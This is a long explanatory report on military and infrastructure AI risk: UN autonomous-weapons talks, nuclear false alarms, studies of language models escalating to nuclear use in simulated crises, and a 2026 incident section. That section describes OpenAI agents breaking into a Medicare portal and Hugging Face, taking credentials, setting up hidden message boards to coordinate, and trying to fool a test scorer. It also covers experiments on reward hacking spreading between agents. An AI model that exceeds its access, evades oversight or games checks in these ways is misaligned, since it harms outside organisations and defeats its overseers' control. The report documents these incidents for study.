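A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft "elements" of a possible agreement, which it adopted on 4 September 2026. The elements are not binding. They describe lethal autonomous weapons, call for human judgement and control, set out measures to reduce risk when states develop and use these weapons, and address accountability. According to the automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last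 minute. The American delegate praised the result and said that several questions needed more time.

The next decision was whether to turn the elements into a treaty. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the text, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict mandate to do so in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. The table gives the main positions from these two accounts and from the proposals made at the conference.

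| State | Position in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
| United States | More expert talks on how existing law applies, with controls left largely to individual states |
| China | A new mandate that every party can accept |
| India | More discussion, and nothing that stigmatises the technology or holds back legitimate research |
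| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support, but no backing for the call by the 50 states |
| France | Negotiations if possible, with some flexibility about the mandate |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding treaty, negotiated within a year |

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the draft text through the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, so the tone is partisan, but the account is specific about the changes in wording. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the proposal had become a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. During the night it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the draft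 still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

The conference ended on 21 November, and states have until 2028 to complete the work they agreed on. They will "elaborate", by consensus, an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that others might see the glass as half empty, as reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The pessimists have the better case, because Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028 under the new mandate. States that want a binding treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere without them,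 but it would not bind the countries building the most advanced weapons.

### The military case for speed

Some targets must be hit quickly, including incoming missiles and mobile launchers, which may drive away soon after firing. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link, no operator can approve a strike, so the drone must either give up or choose a target by itself. Commanders also fear that an enemy will automate first and act while their own officers are still discussing what to do.

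Supporters add that machines could make war less cruel. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the kind of harm humanitarian law is meant to limit. They argue that a weapon with good sensors does not panic or take revenge, and can wait for a clearer view because it does not need to protect itself. This is plausible when the target is a tank in open desert, but much less so in a town, where telling a fighter from a civilian often depends on what people are doing and why.

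The argument from speed is strong for missile defence and moving launchers but weak for buildings. Commanders could have waited another hour for a new photograph of a site that had been on a target list for years. They have a reason to hit many fixed sites at once at the start of a war, before the enemy can move people and equipment out, but planners choose those sites in advance and can check them then.

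### The humanitarian case for a ban

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, proposes to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships.

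The ICRC's reasons for protecting people are partly practical. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine would not risk attacking them. It also expects autonomous weapons to spread to police forces, which may legally use lethal force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals.

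The restriction to military objects addresses targets whose status changes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that still had the bus on its target list would then hit civilians. Minab seems to have been a failure of this general type, since the intelligence showed a base where there was a school. In that case, though, people had every opportunity to notice the error.

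The agreed elements leave out both the ban on targeting people and the restriction to military objects. Even states that want these rules would find them hard to enforce. A drone that needs an operator's approval and one that does not may differ only in a software setting, which no inspector could see from outside and which an army could change overnight. The convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army used them widely, but armies gave up little by agreeing and would lose far more by giving up autonomous drones.

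A ban on autonomous weapons would also not cover systems like Maven, because a person approves each strike. If the reports about the intelligence are right, the children in Minab would have been more likely to survive under a rule that required someone to check a building's current use against recent evidence from outside the target database before a strike.

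## Nuclear false alarms, simulated crises and the pledge to keep launch decisions human

Governments disagree about how far a machine may choose ordinary targets, but seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The other two are Israel and North Korea. Arguments for such a promise usually start with the case of a Soviet officer who did not believe a computer's false alarm.

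### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty that night at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow where computers searched satellite data for launches from American missile fields. The system was meant to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide how to react (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). Tension was high because three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

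Shortly after midnight, the system reported an American missile, then four more, and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Petrov's orders, according to RFE/RL, were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported a malfunction instead.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons. He expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage, not five missiles, and he doubted the satellites. Ground-based radar, which he trusted more, showed nothing unusual, though it could not have detected the missiles until some minutes after launch. He later admitted that he had never been certain. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

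The United States had similar scares. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on the live displays of the North American air defence command as a full-scale Soviet attack. Fighters took off before officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. On 3 June 1980, a failing computer chip replaced zeros with twos in the count of incoming missiles. The totals kept changing and differed between command centres, which helped officers recognise the error, but bomber crews had already started their engines.

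### What a machine would have done

Whether an automatic system would have started a nuclear war in 1983, when a human did not, depends on its launch rule. A system that launched whenever the satellites reported an attack with high confidence would have started one. If the rule had also required confirmation from radar, the system would have waited and found nothing.

Engineers could even have turned Petrov's first reason into a rule, such as ignoring any attack of fewer than 50 missiles. But Petrov could use that reason because he did not have to apply it every time. The rule would have worked in 1983 but not in 1979, when the displays showed a full-scale attack. It would also have given an enemy who learned of it a reason to begin with 49 missiles aimed at the leadership.

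Engineers would have to train a machine-learning system on simulated attacks, because no country has ever recorded a real nuclear missile attack. The false data of November 1979 came from a simulation, so a system trained on such exercises might have classified it as an attack.

Three near misses are too few to support a strong statistical argument, though. If one false alarm in five led to war, the chance of getting through three safely would still be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. A record of three harmless alarms is therefore compatible with very dangerous procedures as well as safe ones. If a false alarm had ended in a full nuclear exchange, nobody would now be studying it, so the surviving cases may make human judgement look better than it is.

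The importance of Petrov's decision is also uncertain. The National Park Service, which runs a museum at a former American missile site, says his decision is credited with preventing a mistaken retaliatory attack. But he had no authority to launch anything. If he had passed the warning on, his superiors could still have noticed that radar showed no missiles, though perhaps with less time and more fear. Petrov thought that his civilian education had mattered and that colleagues with purely military training might have followed the instructions, so the safeguard may have depended partly on who happened to be on duty.

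### From warning to launch

Nuclear command consists of several steps, and AI could enter at any of them. The steps below are simplified.

| Step | What happens | What AI could do | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Satellites and radars look for launches | Separate missiles from sunlight, fires and space rockets | A false alarm in conditions missing from the training data |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether an attack is under way, and whose it is | Combine sensor data and intelligence into one estimate | A confident figure that hides a disagreement between sensors |
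| Advice | Advisers present options to the leader | Draft the options and predict the enemy's reply | Extreme options that look routine, or more material than anyone can absorb |
| Authorisation | The leader decides | Decide in the leader's place | Nobody considers whether the attack is real |
| Launch | Crews verify the order and fire | Verify codes, assign targets or fire | A false order that no crew member can question |

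*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how the information is processed, verified and presented. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is entering nuclear systems before anyone has built the safeguards to manage it.

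Better warning systems would help, since a program that recognised sunlight on clouds would have spared Petrov his decision. But officers' confidence in the alarms could grow faster than the alarms' accuracy. Suppose a system gives a false alarm once every ten years, and a real surprise attack comes once every thousand years. Over a thousand years there would be 100 false alarms and one true one, so an alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If AI cut the false alarms to one a century, that chance would rise to about 9 per cent. Officers who had worked for decades without a false alarm would probably find the next alarm very convincing, even though it would still most likely be false.

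Mistakes may be most dangerous at the assessment stage. Petrov could see that the satellites indicated missiles but the radar did not. If a program had merged the two into a single probability, he would not have seen the disagreement that gave him a reason to doubt the alarm. The display would need to show which evidence was independent, because sources can seem to confirm each other's errors, as the Patriot batteries did.

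AI could lengthen or shorten the time a leader has to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If detecting and assessing an attack takes 5 of those minutes, and sending orders and launching a reply takes 10, a leader who wants to fire before the missiles land has 15 minutes to decide. Cutting the assessment to one minute would give the leader 19. But commanders could also use the faster systems to plan a faster launch, and then the enemy would have less time too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) says AI may compress response times and make failures harder to correct. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI may bury leaders in information during a crisis and amplify their blind spots, so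 a leader with more time could still make a worse decision.

There is a strategic case for automating the launch decision itself, although few people recommend it. An enemy has less reason to try to kill a country's leaders before they can respond if retaliation will follow anyway. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could transmit launch orders after an attack had destroyed the normal command, though most accounts say that officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier experiments suggested that people find automated threats more credible because they leave less room for a change of mind. Gaining credibility this way means giving up a person's ability to judge that an alarm is false, as Petrov did.

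### Flash war

A machine could help start a nuclear war without controlling nuclear weapons. One way is the "flash war" that Hendrycks and colleagues imagined, in which automated defences react to each other too fast for anyone to step in. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former soldier, had already described the idea in his book *Army of None* (2018), comparing such a war to the flash crash.

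Suppose one side's software answers every hostile act with 80 per cent of the force used against it, and the other side's answers with 120 per cent. Each full exchange is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 times as violent as the one before, so the fighting fades. If the second side raises its figure to 130 per cent, the multiple becomes 1.04, and after 50 exchanges the fighting is about seven times as violent as at the start. At one second per reply, that takes 100 seconds. Neither government could find out in advance whether the fighting would fade or escalate, because that depends on both settings and each side keeps its own setting secret.

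A war is harder to stop than a market crash. In 2010 the Chicago exchange paused trading for everyone for five seconds, and other exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. No outside body can stop two armies that quickly. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but any of five nuclear-armed states can veto the demand, and diplomats need hours at best. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight or cancel an attack afterwards. Buyers returned in 2010 because shares were cheap, but after missiles have been fired, nobody can profit in a comparable way from calming things down.

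War is less like trading than the comparison with flash crashes suggests. Trading programs already interact in one electronic market, whereas most weapons still need human orders, and ships and aircraft take minutes or days to move. A flash war is most plausible between air defences, drone swarms or cyber weapons that both sides have set to respond automatically. It would become nuclear only if a leader took the clash for the start of a larger attack. Governments can build in pauses, such as a limit on how many times a force may retaliate before an officer has to approve more, but the side that pauses first may take losses if the other does not.

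Scharre has since turned to nuclear command. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks.

### Language models as national leaders

Nobody can observe how an AI would behave in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have put language models into simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It tested five models, all now long obsolete, ten times in each of three starting situations, for a total of 150 simulations. In each simulation, eight invented nations, all run by copies of one model, chose from 27 actions on each of 14 days. Every model escalated at first, often in sudden jumps. Of the four models with safety training, GPT-4 and Claude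 2.0 made no nuclear attacks, and such attacks made up at most about 0.2 per cent of the other two models' actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear attacks about 7 per cent of the time and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went as follows:

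1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. The simulation revealed both actions at once. It sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, to represent an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents twice turned a slightly less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding ground. Opponents backed down only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level move.

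Deadlines had a large effect. In games with no fixed end, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every match against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won three quarters of them. Deadlines varied by scenario, so they may not explain the whole change. Still, a tester who saw only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged the model.

Payne's scoring rewarded this behaviour. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. Some prompts also encouraged risk-taking, for instance by warning a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. The 95 per cent figure describes models in this game only, and it comes from a small sample of 21 games.

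Two later studies tested models on single decisions. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models for advice in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which real country the model was advising and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, and together with nuclear use they made up between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

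*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, a launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians. Five of the models launched in most runs whatever the circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. With the English prompt, adding an instruction to reason in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37 per cent.

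GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which allows a rough comparison.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis of up to 40 turns | In 64 per cent of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | In under 2 per cent of its answers |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a board game it could win by launching | In 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on language and situation |

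The rates measure different things, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when answering a question. But they differ so much that the set-up clearly matters more than any fixed tendency of the model.

### Do the games predict real advice?

Simulated crises are probably poor predictors of how AI models would advise in a real one. Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but a staff officer would ask directly. In a game, launching may be the right move, as it is for a human player who would never do it in life. Real advice would also be less dramatic, such as a summary of intelligence or a list of options for a commander to compare.

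The inconsistency of the answers is harder to dismiss because it would also affect ordinary advice. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five answers to the same question on escalation agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced an answer without the nuclear threat. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often.

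Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that such findings have caused too much alarm. They repeated part of the Rivera experiment with one small model and asked it to write down ways of reducing tension before it acted. This cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and its nuclear attacks to zero. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The result is encouraging for careful users, but if fewer than 50 extra words can reduce escalation that much, other words can presumably increase it. They also did not measure whether the less aggressive model protected its country's interests.

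The evidence on how models compare with people is weak. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the best direct test. It gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and had three versions of ChatGPT simulate such teams. The game had no nuclear option. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more aggressive in some respects but also more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon. They were bad at imitating disagreement. Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did.

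None of the three nuclear studies from 2026 had human players. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar games tend to be more cautious than their models were, and no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis, but concedes that the human record is short and includes only crises that ended without nuclear use. Some human players would surely have used nuclear weapons too, and without people playing the same game under the same scoring, nobody can tell how much of the 95 per cent is due to the models.

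### What governments have promised

The main commitments differ in how much of the chain from warning to launch they cover.

| Commitment | What it covers | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint statement by the United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Nobody legally |
| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody legally |
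| American defence authorisation act for 2025 | Human action in carrying out a president's decision, and the integrity of nuclear safeguards | The US government, as a statement of policy |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons | Nobody legally |

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the American and Chinese leaders had said this together. The pledge covers only that decision, so a country could let AI detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, and still keep the pledge as long as a person gave the order.

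Under the American statute, AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Because it is a law, an administration cannot revoke it on its own, as it could a Pentagon directive. But the statute sets no penalty and does not define how much a person must know or check before acting. Congress did not pass a stricter 2023 bill, introduced by Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey, that would have barred spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

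The UN resolution, which Mexico proposed, has the widest scope. The text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Despite the word "demands", General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations.

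Every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records that Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea had voted against it in committee a few weeks earlier, along with Argentina and Burundi, but that China had not. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar promise in 2022, so they probably objected less to the principle than to other countries setting terms for their nuclear forces.

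Russia's position is the least clear. Jensen and colleagues list it among the seven states that have promised human control, but it opposed this resolution and a more general one on military AI, which the committee approved by 166 votes to 5. The United States also voted against both, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. China has been more willing to endorse the principle, at least in the brief form that Xi accepted in Lima.

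North Korea has moved in the other direction. Under its 2022 law on nuclear forces, a strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. That may mean standing orders to officers, with no software involved. But the fear of a first strike, and therefore the temptation to automate, is greatest when a single leader controls a small arsenal.

### Checking a promise about software

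Nobody outside a government can currently verify any of these promises. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot see whether an officer's screen displays raw radar data or a model's conclusion. Inspectors would have to examine warning and command software, which is among the most secret things a nuclear state owns, partly because an enemy who understood it could try to deceive or disable it. Even with a complete copy, they could not be sure how the system would behave in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

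Some parts of the pledge would be easier to demonstrate than others. A state could let foreign officers watch a drill in which two people must act before a missile can fire. That would provide evidence about the launch step, but little about what those two people had been led to believe. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. For warning and assessment, these could require that satellite and radar reports reach officers separately, or that a person check the sensor data behind an alert before it goes to a leader.

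The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out a fail-safe review, in which it looks for ways its own systems, including AI, could lead to the use of nuclear weapons by accident or mistake. A government can start a review without waiting for its rivals, and it has good reason to be thorough and honest because one of its own false alarms could lead to its destruction. Other countries would have to take the results on trust.

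## AI agents that entered systems they had not been given in 2026

In June and July 2026, language-model agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government data portal and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Neither organisation had given the agents access, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to break in. Neither break-in disrupted a physical service, but both matter for infrastructure because they show that an agent can gain access to a system without anyone deciding to connect it. In most of the cases so far, somebody decided to connect a machine to a market, a grid or a weapon.

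### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was trying to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. It could not find the figures, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, adds that the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, apparently just to answer the question.

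The agent ran on an internal model that lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's models also accessed the websites of three other Australian agencies without permission. The company says the models took no records about individual patients or crimes.

OpenAI discovered all this only because the Hugging Face break-in led it to review billions of old training and test runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, but did not email Services Australia, which runs the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and the agency's security staff first saw it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, so most of the delay was OpenAI's.

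In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but Stanciuc reports that the agent took login credentials. If so, the first notice understated the breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat.

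### Seven hundred agents and Hugging Face

The larger break-in began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Mistakes in the test made some of the agents' tasks impossible.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that set up the main message board passed its work to a successor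 with a larger computing budget. The successor issued roughly a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active.

Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, mainly to find out how their test was scored rather than to steal answers. Some had worked out within hours how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got their answers, so they looked for a way to fool that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

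The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Greenblatt (2026), a short summary of the full report, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An internal research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 per cent.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. In May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the test, but those on duty advised that it didn't need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they were using for messages. OpenAI took the service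 offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents broke in | 19 June | 11 to 13 July |
| OpenAI noticed | By 12 August | 19 July |
| OpenAI told the victim | 10 September | 20 July |
| The public learned of it | 23 September, from the prime minister | 16 July, from Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July |

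OpenAI chose the scope of the independent investigation, which excluded the company's safeguards, and could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The broad figures are probably sound, since they do not serve OpenAI's interests and the company has not disputed them.

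Researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026). The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported similar escapes, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

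### Utilities that install no AI

A utility can decide how much control to give the AI it buys, but it can't decide this for agents that other people run. Services Australia had not installed the agent that entered its portal and had no contract with OpenAI covering what that agent could do.

Engineers distinguish between an affordance, a channel through which an AI system can affect the world, and a permission, authorisation to do certain things through that channel. The Medicare agent had internet access and enough skill to get past the portal's defences, but no permission to enter. Any organisation with a public website is exposed to agents in the same position.

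Suppose someone asks an agent for the average household electricity use in a small town, and the local utility has the figure but does not publish it. The agent might break into the utility's customer database, much as the OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal. If that database has no link to the control room, the harm is limited to lost data. But utilities have been connecting their operational technology to the internet since the 1990s, and an agent that finds a route from the database to that technology might follow it.

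An AI agent could harm a utility without intending to. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attempt to get in could disrupt service, as Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. The utility might also wait a long time for an explanation. OpenAI itself apparently did not know about the Medicare breach for about 54 days after it happened.

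### Cheating that spreads between agents

The Hugging Face agents worked on the same kind of task and shared a message board, and cheating became normal among them. The incident doesn't clearly show how much they influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have brought together agents that were going to misbehave anyway.

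An experiment can separate the two explanations by controlling what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 such experiments, with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at passing that particular test and told them to report a task they could not complete. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by making the test pass.

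Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of their submissions, where an automatic check labelled each program "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating, because they could still see how it was done. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

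Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later.

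A few cheaters can reach many agents in such a network. If one agent in ten cheats and the cheaters are scattered at random, the chance that at least one of an agent's six neighbours is a cheater is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

so nearly half the agents see a cheat. If all the agents read one shared record, a single cheat is visible to every one of them.

The comparison of 44 with 2 per cent is weaker evidence than the 94 per cent figure first suggests, because agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours. If agents are more likely to cheat on some problems than others, networks working on those problems will have more cheaters and also more agents with cheating neighbours. Other experiments in the series avoid this difficulty. Vaid gave agents records that were identical except that some included one accepted cheat. With the cheat included, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44 to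 96 per cent for one model and from 9 to 86 per cent for another.

Some results were encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks to 12 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without them. But warnings were much less effective after the check had accepted a cheat, when 82 per cent still cheated. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. All the tasks were of one kind, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

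The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case in which the experimenters arranged less. A swarm of agents was working on mathematical proofs, and the platform automatically put every accepted proof into a shared library. Agents looking there for good methods found fraudulent ones.

This is a problem for anyone who tests agents one at a time, because a model that cheats in 7 per cent of solo tests might seem acceptable for a job with some human checking and then behave quite differently in a team. Suppose a utility has 200 maintenance agents that share a log of completed jobs. One of them raises the threshold of a recurring alarm so that it stops sounding, and the software marks the job as done. If the others read the log and do the same, the operators will lose warnings all over the network while every job appears finished. Someone would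 then have to find and reverse each change, whereas a restart could fix the single fault that disabled FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003.

### How hard it is to cause a large blackout

A catastrophic attack on a grid would still be difficult. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers people who deliberately use AI to attack the American grid. To cause $100 billion of damage, they would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

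A hundred million people without power for seven days is 700 million person-days, at about $143 each. At the same rate, $10 billion of damage would mean 70 million person-days, such as 10 million people without power for a week. The 2003 blackout, which no attacker caused, cost the United States up to $10 billion in 2003 dollars, so only the smaller scenario has a precedent in size.

GovAI looked at two ways of causing the larger blackout and found no single technical obstacle that a clever AI system could remove. The hard part is coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. GovAI advises against making the $100 billion scenario the trigger for costly precautions, because AI that could help unskilled attackers carry it out would probably be more dangerous in other fields. It considers $10 billion attacks qualitatively easier and a more useful threshold. A few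 leading states may already be able to carry out the larger attack, but they have to fear retaliation.

The Hugging Face attack complicates this a little, because hundreds of agents divided up work and shared results for days, the kind of coordination GovAI describes as scarce. But they were attacking one company's software, which responded immediately to each attempt. The American grid has many owners and equipment of many makes and ages, and keeping it down for a week means defeating the crews trying to restore it. Fear of retaliation would not restrain an agent trying to pass a test, but such an agent would have no reason to keep 100 million people without power.

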